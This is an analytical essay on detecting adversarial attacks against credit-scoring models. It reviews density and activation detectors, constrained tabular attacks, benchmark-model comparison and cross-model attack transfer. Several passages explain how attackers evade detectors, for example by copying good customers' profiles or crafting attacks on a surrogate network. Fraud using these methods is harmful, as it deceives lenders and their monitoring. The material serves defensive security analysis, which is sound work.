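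The kernel density results were the most direct evidence against the shared assumption. On photographs, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time, so by this measure the attack usually made the image look more ordinary. On digits, the detector forced the attacker to make larger changes, which people could begin to notice. But the attack worked equally well when the attacker didn't have the defender's data and estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training images. A fraudster with a modest sample of good customers' records might be able to do something similar.

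Carlini and Wagner considered every detector they tested completely broken except the one that randomly switches off parts of the network (dropout). It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack. They then redesigned the attack to fool many randomly altered copies of the network at once. This required larger changes to the inputs, but the changes were still invisible on photographs.

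They concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary images. They also asked designers to report the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, use strong attacks and test on more than images of digits. Their experiments show that an observed difference between ordinary and attacked inputs may be specific to the attack method or the dataset, and that a detector built on it may fail as soon as the attacker changes method. The experiments don't prove that no detector can work.

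### Repairing records to satisfy the rules

Integrity constraints do not rely on the shared assumption, because a record that breaks a true rule is invalid however close it lies to the others. An attacker can evade them by submitting only valid records. Constrained Adaptive Attack, which Simonetto and colleagues designed for this purpose, handles four kinds of constraint: which fields the attacker can change, each field's minimum and maximum, whether a field holds whole numbers or categories, and how fields must relate to one another.

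The attack starts with gradient descent, much as for images, and subtracts the penalties for broken rules from the quantity it is designed to increase. It sets the change to zero for any field the attacker can't alter. After each step, it repairs the candidate record by rounding whole-number fields towards their original values, so that rounding can't push them past a limit, and recalculating any field that other fields determine.

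For example, an applicant might have debts of 4,000 and 5,000 and a declared total of 9,000. If the search lowers the first debt to 3,200.6, the repair rounds it up to 3,201 and changes the total to 8,201. The repair covers only rules in which one field equals an expression in the others, because correcting one side of a more complicated rule could break another. For the remaining rules, the attack relies on the penalties.

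Gradient descent often fails to find a valid record, so the attack uses up to three methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation and applying each later one only to the cases still unsolved. The last method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that break fewer rules, fool the model more and stay closer to the original. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so in principle it could also attack the lender's boosted trees.

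Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on three neural networks for each of three datasets. They attacked only the cases an attacker would care about, such as loan applications that the model should refuse, and counted any invalid record as a failed attack.

| Dataset | Rules linking fields | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 10 | 67% to 71% | 0.1% to 13.5% |
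| Phishing addresses | 14 | 93% to 94% | 9% to 49% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95% to 98% | 41% to 95% |

A monitor that checked these rules would catch none of the successful attacks, because they all satisfy them. The rules can still make attacks harder to find. On the botnet data, gradient descent found no successful attacks on any of the three networks, and the genetic algorithm seriously damaged only one. The 360 rules probably contributed to this resistance, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Credit records had much less protection. Against one credit network, the gradient methods alone left accuracy at 48% to 58%, while the full attack cut it to 13.5%, so a test that used only gradients would have greatly overstated that network's safety.

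Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy later used the same attack in *TabularBench* (2024), a public benchmark of more than 200 tabular models. The benchmark compares hardened models, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence about monitors.

The lender's most valuable rules tie a field the applicant controls to one the applicant doesn't. Requiring reported income to agree with payroll records, for example, is a real obstacle to manipulation. A rule that total debt must equal the sum of self-reported debts does little, because the applicant can change both.

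### Why a copied profile raises no alarm

An attacker who copies a good customer's profile doesn't have to search for a valid record. The copied details already satisfy every integrity constraint, and an autoencoder reconstructs them as well as it does any other ordinary record. If that customer is among the reference points, the distance from the copied record to its nearest neighbour is zero.

This problem isn't specific to any one detector. Suppose the attacker copies customers at random, so that the copied profiles $x'$ have the same distribution as the ordinary inputs $x$. Then for any alarm score $s$ and threshold $\tau$,

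$$P(s(x') > \tau) = P(s(x) > \tau)$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false alarm rate. If the lender accepts false alarms on 2% of ordinary applications, it will catch 2% of the copied profiles, and a more elaborate score can't improve on that. An attacker who avoids copying customers with unusual details will be caught even less often.

To detect a copied profile, the lender needs other records or outside information, such as proof of identity. Submitting one profile 200 times would raise the counts in the same leaves of a random forest and could trigger a check for similar queries. An attacker who instead copied 200 different customers once each could keep those counts looking normal.

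### Detectors published in 2026

Recent detectors examine the features of large networks instead of raw pixels, and they use more sensitive statistics. Their results are often close to perfect against attackers who do not know about the detector, but the tests with adaptive attackers, who design their attacks to evade it, are less convincing.

*USAD* compares whole batches of images, an approach that had failed on pixels in 2017, but uses their features instead. It measures how widely the features of a batch of queries are spread and how much each image's features vary when random noise is added to it. It compares both measurements with those from a set of clean images. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the queries and clean images together, divides them into new groups and recalculates the difference. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled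 ones. This keeps the false alarm rate for a batch at 5% or less, provided that ordinary traffic still resembles the clean set.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 per pixel value, *USAD* detected essentially every batch of 10 attacked images. When the attacker also tried to reduce the detector's statistic, the detector caught 82% of batches of 10 and 100% of batches of 30. But that attack ran for only five steps, and Tramèr and colleagues had criticised tests that stopped after 20 to 40 steps.

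An appendix reports a longer attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method and run for 200 steps, that reduced detection to 45% even with batches of 50. A rival detector that scores images one at a time caught none of the adversarial images. The two attacks limit the size of the change differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 45% figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do. It may still be too high, because the attack used one fixed weight for evading the detector.

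An attacker can also hide among ordinary users. In another test, with a budget of 8/255 and no attempt at evasion, attacks made up only part of each batch of 1,000 images. *USAD* detected 96% of the batches when attacks made up 10% of the images, 40% when they made up 5%, and 7%, barely above the false alarm rate, when they made up 1%.

Larger batches bring limited gains because the precision of the comparison depends on $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of clean reference images and $m$ is the number of queries. The test used 100 reference images, so increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries raised this quantity only from 33 to 91. According to the paper's analysis, detecting attacks that make up half as large a share of the batch requires about four times this quantity. The defender can also collect more reference images, but a batch alarm still doesn't identify which of the 1,000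 inputs to reject.

*GeoDetect* scores images individually, which is closer to what the lender needs. Against attackers unaware of the detector, its nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of at least 99.5% for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. In the main adaptive test, the attacker tried to avoid detection by subtracting 0.1 times the alarm score from the quantity the attack tried to increase. The AUC fell to between 60% and 74% for CLIP, and to between 50% and 74% for two other models. The paper calls the detector robust in this setting, but an AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

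Local intrinsic dimensionality looked stronger in some cases, with an AUC as high as 95% under adaptive attack, but in one case its AUC fell from 99% to 32%. For some other attacks, the AUC rose when the attacker tried to evade the detector, in one instance from 74% to 90%. The higher figure can't represent the worst case, because an attacker could have kept the original attack. Some of the increase may come from the detector, which used fewer neighbours in the adaptive test. The attacker also had to use different reference images from the detector's, which fairly models an attacker with partial knowledge but makes the test weaker than a full white-box attack.

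*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies activation analysis to models that answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder represents the model's internal activity using 32,768 features, at most 64 of which can be active at any position in the image. The method selects the 256 features whose activity increases most under known attacks. It then flags any image that activates more of these features than 98% of clean images do.

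The researchers also tried the more familiar alarm score, the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and found negligible differences between clean and attacked images. Results may differ for loan records, but this finding shows that attacked inputs are not always harder to reconstruct.

Counting the selected features worked much better. A version that combined three layers kept precision and recall above 90% in most tests on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as medical scans after training on everyday pictures. Unfamiliar attacks were harder to detect. When the researchers selected features with an older attack and tested with a newer one, performance dropped significantly at the default layer but held up well at an early layer. They also set each threshold with only 100 clean images, so the threshold for a 2% false alarm rate depended on the two or so highest scores. The three main test settings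 vary the images and the attack method but not whether the attacker knows about the detector, so they provide no evidence about an attacker who deliberately avoids activating those 256 features.

Detectors of internal activity may also stop working when a classifier is replaced or upgraded, because the classifier's features change, as *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) points out. Its method keeps most of the old detector and trains a small adapter that translates the new model's features for it. Across three image datasets and three changes of network, this gave better overall results than training a new detector from scratch, under attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available. A lender that retrains its model every quarter would face the same problem with leaf counts, because every new forest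 has different leaves.

### Comparing an input with its neighbours' outcomes

Most of these detectors rely on neural-network features, which the lender's boosted trees don't have. *BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) works with any classifier, including decision trees and support vector machines. It is based on an idea from chemistry, where researchers trust a model's predictions only for compounds similar to those in its training data.

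*BAARD* requires an input to pass three stages. First, the input's values must fall within the range of the training data. Then the input must lie close enough to individual training examples, and finally the labels of those neighbours must agree with the model's prediction.

The range and distance checks are ordinary anomaly detection and would miss the applicant who raises a reported income from 39,900 to 40,100. The last stage could catch that applicant. If most people with similar applications defaulted but the complex model predicts repayment, the disagreement is suspicious even though the application looks normal.

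To pass this stage, the applicant has to change the application enough that the nearest past customers are good risks, which probably means misstating several fields by noticeable amounts. A copied profile still passes, since its neighbours repaid their loans. But the check no longer depends on attacks looking unusual, because it uses the neighbours as a simple second model and tests whether the two models agree.

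## Comparing a complex model with a trusted simple one

Hall's benchmark model extends the idea behind BAARD's last stage by replacing the handful of similar customers with a complete second model. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, one adversarial example may not fool every model, so a disagreement between models can signal an attack. It can also mean that one model has made an ordinary mistake, or that the complex model has picked up a pattern the simple one can't represent.

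### The procedure

For the lender, the comparison has four steps:

1. The lender scores each application with both the boosted trees and the logistic regression.
2. It measures the gap between the two risk estimates.
3. It compares the gap with a threshold. To set this in advance, the lender runs both models on past applications that it believes were honest and that it did not use for training. With 10,000 of these and a tolerable false alarm rate of 2%, it picks the threshold that only the 200 largest gaps exceed.
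4. If the gap is within the threshold, the complex model's estimate stands. Otherwise the lender uses the benchmark model's estimate or passes the application to an underwriter, and records the incident.

The applications in step 3 have to be new to both models. Boosted trees fit their own training cases unusually closely, so the gaps between the two models on those cases would not resemble the gaps on live applications.

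The two estimates also have to be on the same scale. If the benchmark model was built during a recession and overestimates everyone's risk, even honest applicants will show a gap between the two estimates. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's estimates so that, for example, about 5% of the applicants it scores at 5% default. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, tried three calibration methods on nine credit-risk datasets. The methods brought badly calibrated models closer together, but they could push well-calibrated models further apart, especially when a flexible method had few cases to learn from. A lender that recalibrates either model should therefore measure the gaps again and reset the threshold.

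Step 4 can backfire if an applicant learns how to get a low risk estimate from the benchmark logistic regression alone. Suppose the complex model estimates the applicant's risk at 31% and the benchmark estimates it at 4%. The gap raises an alarm, the lender falls back to the 4% estimate, and the applicant gets a loan that the lender would have refused based on the complex model. The lender can prevent this by raising an alarm only when the benchmark's estimate is higher.

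### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure is whether the two models choose different labels. This is a strict test for a weak benchmark when there are many possible labels, so *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) used a looser one. A random forest checked a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, and the monitor raised an alarm only if the network's label was not among the forest's $k$ most likely classes. The forest needed $k = 22$ to include the right class about 77% of the time, which matched the network's accuracy with a single guess.

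With $k$ at 1, the monitor reached an AUC of 96% to 98% against three attacks and 87% against the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. With $k$ at 22, it did better against the single-step attack (94%) and worse against the others (74% to 86%). These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the main test left out ordinary images that the network misclassified, and the attacker did not know what kind of detector was in use. The results tables also give no false alarm rate, and the forest must disagree with the network very often when $k$ is 1, since it needs 22 guesses to match it.

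The label test has a more basic flaw for a lender with two possible decisions. If the lender uses the complex model's decision when the two models agree and the benchmark's when they differ, the final decision is always the benchmark's, and the complex model has no effect. The label test makes sense only if a person reviews the disagreements.

A second measure is the distance between the models' probability vectors, the lists of probabilities they give to each class. Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues (2023), in *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation*, used Jeffreys divergence, among other measures. For vectors $P$ and $Q$ it is

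$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (P_i - Q_i)\,\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Kumar and colleagues' system, Fides, checks a large image model running on someone else's server against a small model running in protected hardware. The attack they studied changes the large model's output, not its input. Tampering raised the divergence between the models' outputs when the two had agreed beforehand, but tended to lower it when they had already disagreed. The distributions of divergence with and without an attack also overlapped, increasingly so with more classes, so no single threshold could separate them cleanly. They instead trained a small neural network on both models' output vectors and their divergences, which detected attacks with up to 98% accuracy. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) also feeds both models' outputs to a trained classifier. This avoids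 choosing a distance measure by hand, but the classifier has to learn from examples of attacks.

The third measure, the difference in log-odds, suits a lender best. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. If the complex model's estimate is $p$ and the benchmark's is $q$, the gap is

$$g = \left|\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\,\right|$$

Logistic regression sums its weighted fields on this scale, and boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually sum their outputs on it too. With two classes, the Jeffreys divergence is half the product of the probability difference and $g$, so it reflects the gap on both scales. The table shows the measures for five invented applications, using the lender's usual approval limit of 5%.

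| Complex model | Benchmark model | Decisions | Difference in percentage points | Jeffreys divergence | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 31% | Differ | 27 | 0.32 | 2.38 |
| 4% | 8% | Differ | 4 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 4.9% | 5.1% | Differ | 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 67% | Both refuse | 27 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.2% | 2% | Both approve | 1.8 | 0.021 | 2.32 |

In the first row, the odds of default are 0.04/0.96, or 0.042, under the complex model and 0.31/0.69, or 0.449, under the benchmark, which is almost 11 times as high. The logarithms are −3.18 and −0.80, a gap of 2.38. If the lender's threshold is 2.0, this gap triggers an alarm. The lender then either refuses the application based on the 31% estimate or asks an underwriter to review it.

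The other rows show where each measure goes wrong. The label test gives a trivial difference between 4.9% and 5.1% the same weight as the difference in the first case. The fourth application has the same percentage-point gap as the first, although both models would refuse the fourth. Log-odds flag the last application, although both models rate the borrower as safe. A sensible rule for this lender would combine the label test with log-odds, raising an alarm when the complex model approves, the benchmark refuses and the log-odds gap exceeds the threshold.

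Even then, a threshold of 2.0 lets an attacker create a large gap between the two models' scores. An application that scores 5% on the complex model can score up to 28% on the benchmark without raising an alarm. The risky applicant in the second row, who cut the complex model's estimate from 8% to 4%, stays well below the threshold.

### Benchmarking in bank validation

Banks compare models mainly to find mistakes in them. Many lenders already have a suitable benchmark in logistic regression, because it remains the standard method in regulated consumer lending and machine learning was introduced as its challenger, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

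For 15 years the main US guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). OCC (2011) defines benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models, and includes it in ongoing monitoring. When the model and the benchmark differ, the bank should investigate why and by how much, and whether the difference is within the expected range. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the benchmark is itself only "an alternative prediction". Close agreement is evidence for the model, but the text warns against taking too much comfort from it.

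Hall's monitor uses this method for another purpose. In SR 11-7, a discrepancy may lead the bank to revise the model, while in Hall's version it determines what happens to one application. This is much harder, because two models can both predict an average default rate of 3% across a portfolio, which would reassure a validator, and still differ by 27 percentage points on a particular applicant. The benchmark in SR 11-7 may also be the better model. SR 11-7 gives the example of derivatives pricing models, which a bank can check against more accurate models that take too long to run every day. A lender's logistic regression is usually less accurate than the complex model, so the lender has less reason to let it overrule that model.

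The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It lists benchmarking to other models as one practical way to assess whether a model is conceptually sound, but its section on ongoing monitoring no longer mentions benchmarking. The guidance covers conventional machine learning such as boosted trees but excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying. A bank could reasonably cite either document in support of keeping a benchmark model, though neither discusses attackers, or comparing two models on every live application, when it describes benchmarking.

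### What makes a benchmark trustworthy

Hall's O'Reilly article allows the benchmark to be either a transparent model or one trained on a trusted data source and pipeline, and requires it to remain secure and unchanged. Transparency helps an underwriter understand the benchmark's estimate, but it doesn't stop the same fault from affecting both models. To prevent this, the lender needs three kinds of separation.

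The simple model is more useful as a check if it is trained on separate data. If an insider has relabelled some defaulted loans as repaid, two models trained on those records will both learn that such borrowers are safe, and their predictions will stay close. Training the simple model on an archived dataset from before the insider had access would avoid this problem.

The second is a separate pipeline, the code that collects, cleans and converts each record before scoring. If a faulty or sabotaged conversion step multiplies some incomes by ten and both models receive the converted figures, both may approve. SR 26-2 warns more generally that shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at once. A U.S. Bank presentation quotes an earlier Fed letter, SR 15-18, which recommends benchmark models "developed and run independently of primary models".

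The third is protected code. SR 11-7 called for controls that let only approved people change a model's code and that logged every change. The benchmark needs at least the same protection, preferably under different staff, because someone who can edit both models can make them agree on any output.

An unchanged benchmark, however, will slowly diverge from the complex model, which the lender will retrain as its customers and the economy change. Gaps on honest applications then widen, and a threshold set two years ago produces more and more false alarms. The lender can occasionally retrain the benchmark on checked data, but each retraining gives an attacker another chance to interfere.

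Even if the two models are fully separate, they score the same application, so a false income figure on the form affects both. Taking the benchmark's income figure from payroll records instead would help, just as those records make an integrity constraint harder to cheat.

A surrogate, trained to imitate the complex model's predictions, makes a poor benchmark because it also learns the complex model's mistakes. If the boosted trees wrongly classify Tuesday applicants as safe, the surrogate will tend to do the same. A simple surrogate may still expose a sudden jump at a cut-off, since a logistic regression can't reproduce it, but it won't reveal a broad error that it has copied. Its advantages are that it needs no data on which loans defaulted and that it produces fewer false alarms, because it agrees with the complex model more often.

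In Fides, Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to approximate a large one and protected the small model in secure hardware. This works against a dishonest server, because the small model only has to estimate what the large model would have output. It gives much less protection against an altered input, because the large model's output is then wrong even when the server reports it faithfully.

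Work on images has aimed for models that differ more from each other. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) pairs a classifier with a network trained in a fundamentally different way, so that an attack is less likely to transfer from one to the other. The 2018 work on decision mismatch requires models that differ substantially in structure and perform equally well. The lender's two models differ enough in structure, but they probably don't perform equally well.

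### Why honest applications raise alarms

Disagreement on ordinary inputs puts a floor under the false alarm rate. Suppose a decision is either right or wrong. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary applicants for whom only the complex model is right, and $b$ the share for whom only the benchmark is. When two models make different yes-or-no decisions, exactly one of them is right, so

$$\text{disagreement} = a + b, \qquad \text{gain in accuracy} = a - b$$

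The models' rate of disagreement must therefore be at least as large as the complex model's gain in accuracy over the benchmark. If the benchmark is wrong on 10% of applicants and the complex model on 8%, they disagree on at least 2%, and on as many as 18% if they never make the same mistake. If they disagreed on 6%, the complex model would be right in two-thirds of those cases, so a lender that always fell back to the benchmark would worsen its decisions on 4% of applicants and improve them on only 2%.

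Raising a numerical threshold cuts these false alarms, but the complex model still earns its keep only where the two disagree.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, found that XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, outperformed logistic regression on the same credit bureau records. AUC was 0.865 for logistic regression and 0.883 for XGBoost. In a simulation with a 3% risk limit, logistic regression approved 65.2% of applicants and XGBoost approved 67.7%, yet XGBoost approved at least 9% fewer people who went on to default.

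At least 2.5% of all applicants must therefore have been approved by XGBoost and refused by logistic regression, the pattern the lender's monitor looks for. The real share is probably higher, because XGBoost also refused some people whom logistic regression would have accepted. Lenders call the applicants whose decision changes between two models a swap set, a term Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) uses for planning a switch to a new model. Many of these cases are probably near the limit, and a log-odds threshold would let them through. But if the lender refused everyone the benchmark refused, it would lose the whole increase in approvals. The benchmark also isn't obviously the model to trust. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compared a deep-learning model with conventional credit scores and found that the scores misclassified many borrowers, especially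 risky ones.

Models can also disagree when they are about equally accurate, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of it. Both start with the most accurate model of a given type and consider every other model of that type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher (here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for error, not a perturbation budget). *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that could change if one of these models replaced the most accurate one. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of them.

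Marx and colleagues also proved that if the best model has error rate $R$, discrepancy can be at most $2R + \epsilon$, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. In one of their examples, four classifiers each get 25 of 100 cases wrong, and any two disagree on 50.

On 5,380 records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the best linear model had an error rate of about 33%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. These are worst cases, found by searching for the models that disagree most. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. These figures are probably closer to what an organisation would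 see if it picked its second model without trying to make it disagree.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019. For about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the rest. The scoring weights varied a great deal, so the agreement did not come from the models being copies of each other. Singh and Castillo suggest that it came partly from their extra requirements, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a person's risk score.

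A lender can't assume the 9% disagreement rate applies to its own models, because all 78 models were of the same simple type and reoffending is harder to predict than default. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) observes that, in medical models, a higher error rate leaves more room for conflicting predictions. A measure from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) fits the lender's case better, because it gives the share of people whose risk estimate changes by at least a chosen amount across equally good models. If the lender referred all of them to an underwriter, that share would be its referral rate. A monitor with only one benchmark would refer fewer people, since it compares just one pair of models.

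The disagreements are also unevenly spread. In the Catalan data they were concentrated near the decision boundary. Cavus found that in credit data they disproportionately affected people with the rarer outcome, which is usually default. Both patterns help an attacker, because a risky applicant who needs to get just under the 5% limit is in the region where models most often disagree about honest applications.

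In the Catalan study, CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that outside auditors had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on reoffenders and on everyone else) of 70.7%, against 70.0% for the simple scoring models. A lender whose complex model adds this little accuracy could make its decisions with the simple benchmark model alone. It would still face attacks on that model, but would no longer have to reconcile two models.

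## Whether one attack can fool both models

Comparing two models catches an attack only when the complex model's estimate falls and the benchmark model's stays about the same. If the same altered application lowers both estimates, the gap stays small and the lender approves the loan. An attacker can cause this without trying to fool the benchmark model, because adversarial examples made against one model often transfer to another.

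### Why attacks transfer

Models trained for the same task tend to learn the same patterns. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes two logistic regressions trained on different sets of images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

For models that add up weighted fields, a little arithmetic shows how much carries over. Suppose an attacker moves every field by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the first model's score the most. The second model's score then falls by

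$$\epsilon\,(A - D)$$

where $A$ adds up the sizes of the second model's weights on fields where the two models' weights have the same sign, and $D$ does the same for fields where the signs differ. If the fields with matching signs carry 90% of the second model's total weight, the attack has 80% of the effect of one designed for that model.

Neural networks don't have one fixed weight per field, but their weaknesses can overlap too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, which roughly means an attacker can combine 25 independent directions of change. The more such directions each model has, the more likely some combination will fool both. An attack built on one model still doesn't reliably fool another, and Goodfellow notes that an attacker who trains a stand-in model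 on separate data depends partly on luck.

### Transfer between types of model

The lender's two models are of different types, which ought to make it harder for one attack to fool both. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether attacks on one type of model also fool other types. They used handwritten digits and compared a neural network, a logistic regression, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin).

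They first tested whether attacks transfer between models of the same type, training five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks made on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, while for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. A lender therefore can't expect much protection from keeping the weights of a logistic regression secret, because an attacker with similar data could train another one and use it to develop attacks.

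Papernot and colleagues then trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training images and tried each model's adversarial examples on the others. Attacks made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, and no set of attacks fooled it more than 38% of the time. The logistic regression was considerably more vulnerable to attacks made on other types of model than the neural network was. This is bad for the lender, whose monitor relies on the simple model resisting attacks made on the complex one.

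An attacker could also start from the benchmark model, which is easier to attack, and the 87% figure suggests that the same attack may well fool a tree-based model. But the lender's model adds up the outputs of hundreds of boosted trees and may behave differently from a single tree. Adding more benchmarks would give only limited protection, since 44% of the attacks made on the logistic regression still fooled the majority when all five models voted.

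These figures are ten years old and need careful interpretation. The attacks on the network and the logistic regression changed each pixel by a quarter of its full range, which is easy to see. The rates also include any digits that a model would have misclassified without the attack. The attacks on the decision tree, the closest case to an attack on the lender's complex model, changed the images only about a tenth as much as the others, so their transfer rates aren't comparable.

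An attack that fools both models can still fail a gap test. Digit classifiers have ten possible labels, so one model may label an altered 3 as an 8 while the other labels it as a 5. A monitor that compares labels raises an alarm because the two wrong answers differ. If a lender's models can only approve or reject a loan, two wrong decisions always match, and the same monitor raises no alarm.

The reverse case matters more to the lender. If the complex model estimates an applicant's risk at 5% and the benchmark estimates it at 20%, the benchmark still correctly classifies the application as one to refuse. A transfer experiment would count this as a failed attack on the benchmark. But the log-odds gap is only 1.56, so a monitor with a threshold of 2.0 would not flag the application.

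### Evidence from credit records

*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the lender's situation, although its aim was to tell refused applicants what would have got them the loan, not to study attacks. Its method, CADEX, follows a model's gradient to find a changed application that gets the opposite decision. The method limits how many fields can change and can rule out impossible changes, such as getting younger.

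They trained a small neural network on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and looked for up to ten such changes per person. They then tried the changes on a random forest trained on the same applicants, using only people on whom the two models had initially agreed. The forest's decision flipped for 86.1% of the changes. For 95.2% of people, at least one change flipped both models' decisions.

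Two models can agree because both have learned something true, so the 86% figure does not show that they share 86% of their flaws. One refused applicant, for example, would have got the loan with a longer employment history. People with steady jobs probably do repay more often, and both models had learned this. The reason for the agreement makes no difference to the monitor, because an applicant who falsely claims the longer history gets the same two low estimates. A lender that tells refused applicants what would have got them the loan also shows dishonest ones what to claim next time.

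Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured transfer with deliberate attacks and a wider range of models. They attacked each model with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which produces records that satisfy the dataset's rules, then tested those records on the other models. The table shows some of their results for a credit dataset with 28 fields. Each figure is the share of cases in the attacked class that the model classified correctly.

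| Model tested | No attack | Attack made on XGBoost | Attack made on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 39.2% | 6.5% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% | 30.3% | 7.6% |
| VIME (neural network) | 67.1% | 50.7% | 2.8% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 63.8% | 62.1% |

Attacks made on XGBoost also fooled the random forest and RLN quite often, VIME less often and STG hardly ever. Attacks made on VIME did as much damage to XGBoost as attacks made on XGBoost itself. One likely reason is that the attack can use gradients on a neural network but has to rely on a slower search against trees. An attacker facing boosted trees may therefore do better to train a neural network on similar data, make the attacks on that network and use them against the trees.

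STG would make a good benchmark here, since it would disagree with XGBoost about most of the successful attacks. It also withstood a direct attack better than any other model, still classifying 52.6% of cases correctly. But it was almost as accurate as XGBoost before the attack, so a lender that had such a model could use it to make the decisions instead. The study didn't include logistic regression, and its results varied so much between models, from RLN to STG, that they give little basis for guessing how logistic regression would have done.

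The results also depend heavily on the data. On a set of phishing addresses, attacks on XGBoost cut the random forest's figure only from 95.9% to 78.8%. On hospital records, attacks on a network called TabNet cut the forest's figure from 49% to 12%, but XGBoost's only from 80% to 67%. A lender would have to measure transfer on its own two models before relying on the comparison.

Attackers may not need to train a model. Djilani and colleagues also crafted attacks against TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model (a large network pretrained on artificial tables). It takes up to 10,000 labelled past records alongside each new one and makes a prediction without further training. On the credit data, attacks crafted against it cut XGBoost's figure from 67.9% to 32.7% and the random forest's from 64.6% to 30.8%. Someone with a few thousand similar loan records could try this at little expense.

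An attacker can also deliberately make transfer more likely. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) attacked one image network and tried the results on 1,024 others with the same design but different random starting values. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the other networks 38% of the time on average, and a ten-step version fooled them 59% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack, set to keep altering the image until the wrong class led by a wide margin, left the other networks only 5.9% accurate. That attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Networks of one design also probably share more weaknesses than a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression do. Still, the result suggests that transfer rates for attacks that stop as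 soon as they succeed underestimate what an attacker can achieve.

### Detectors built on disagreement

Detectors that compare two models have done well in tests, but mostly against attacks designed to fool only the first. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* reports that its detector, which compares two neural networks, caught 91% to 97% of attacks, depending on which of four gradient-based methods produced them. The detection rate also stayed above 90% for kinds of attack that were absent from its training data.

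For each image, the researchers picked one of the two networks at random and attacked only that one. They increased the distortion gradually and stopped as soon as the chosen network made a mistake. They kept the changes small to make the attacks harder to detect, but this probably made them easier to detect by looking for disagreement between the networks, because an image that barely fools one network is unlikely to fool another.

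False alarms were also frequent. About half the test images were attacks, so the reported accuracy and detection rates imply that the detector flagged roughly 7% to 11% of ordinary images. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 honest applications would refer 700 to 1,100 of them.

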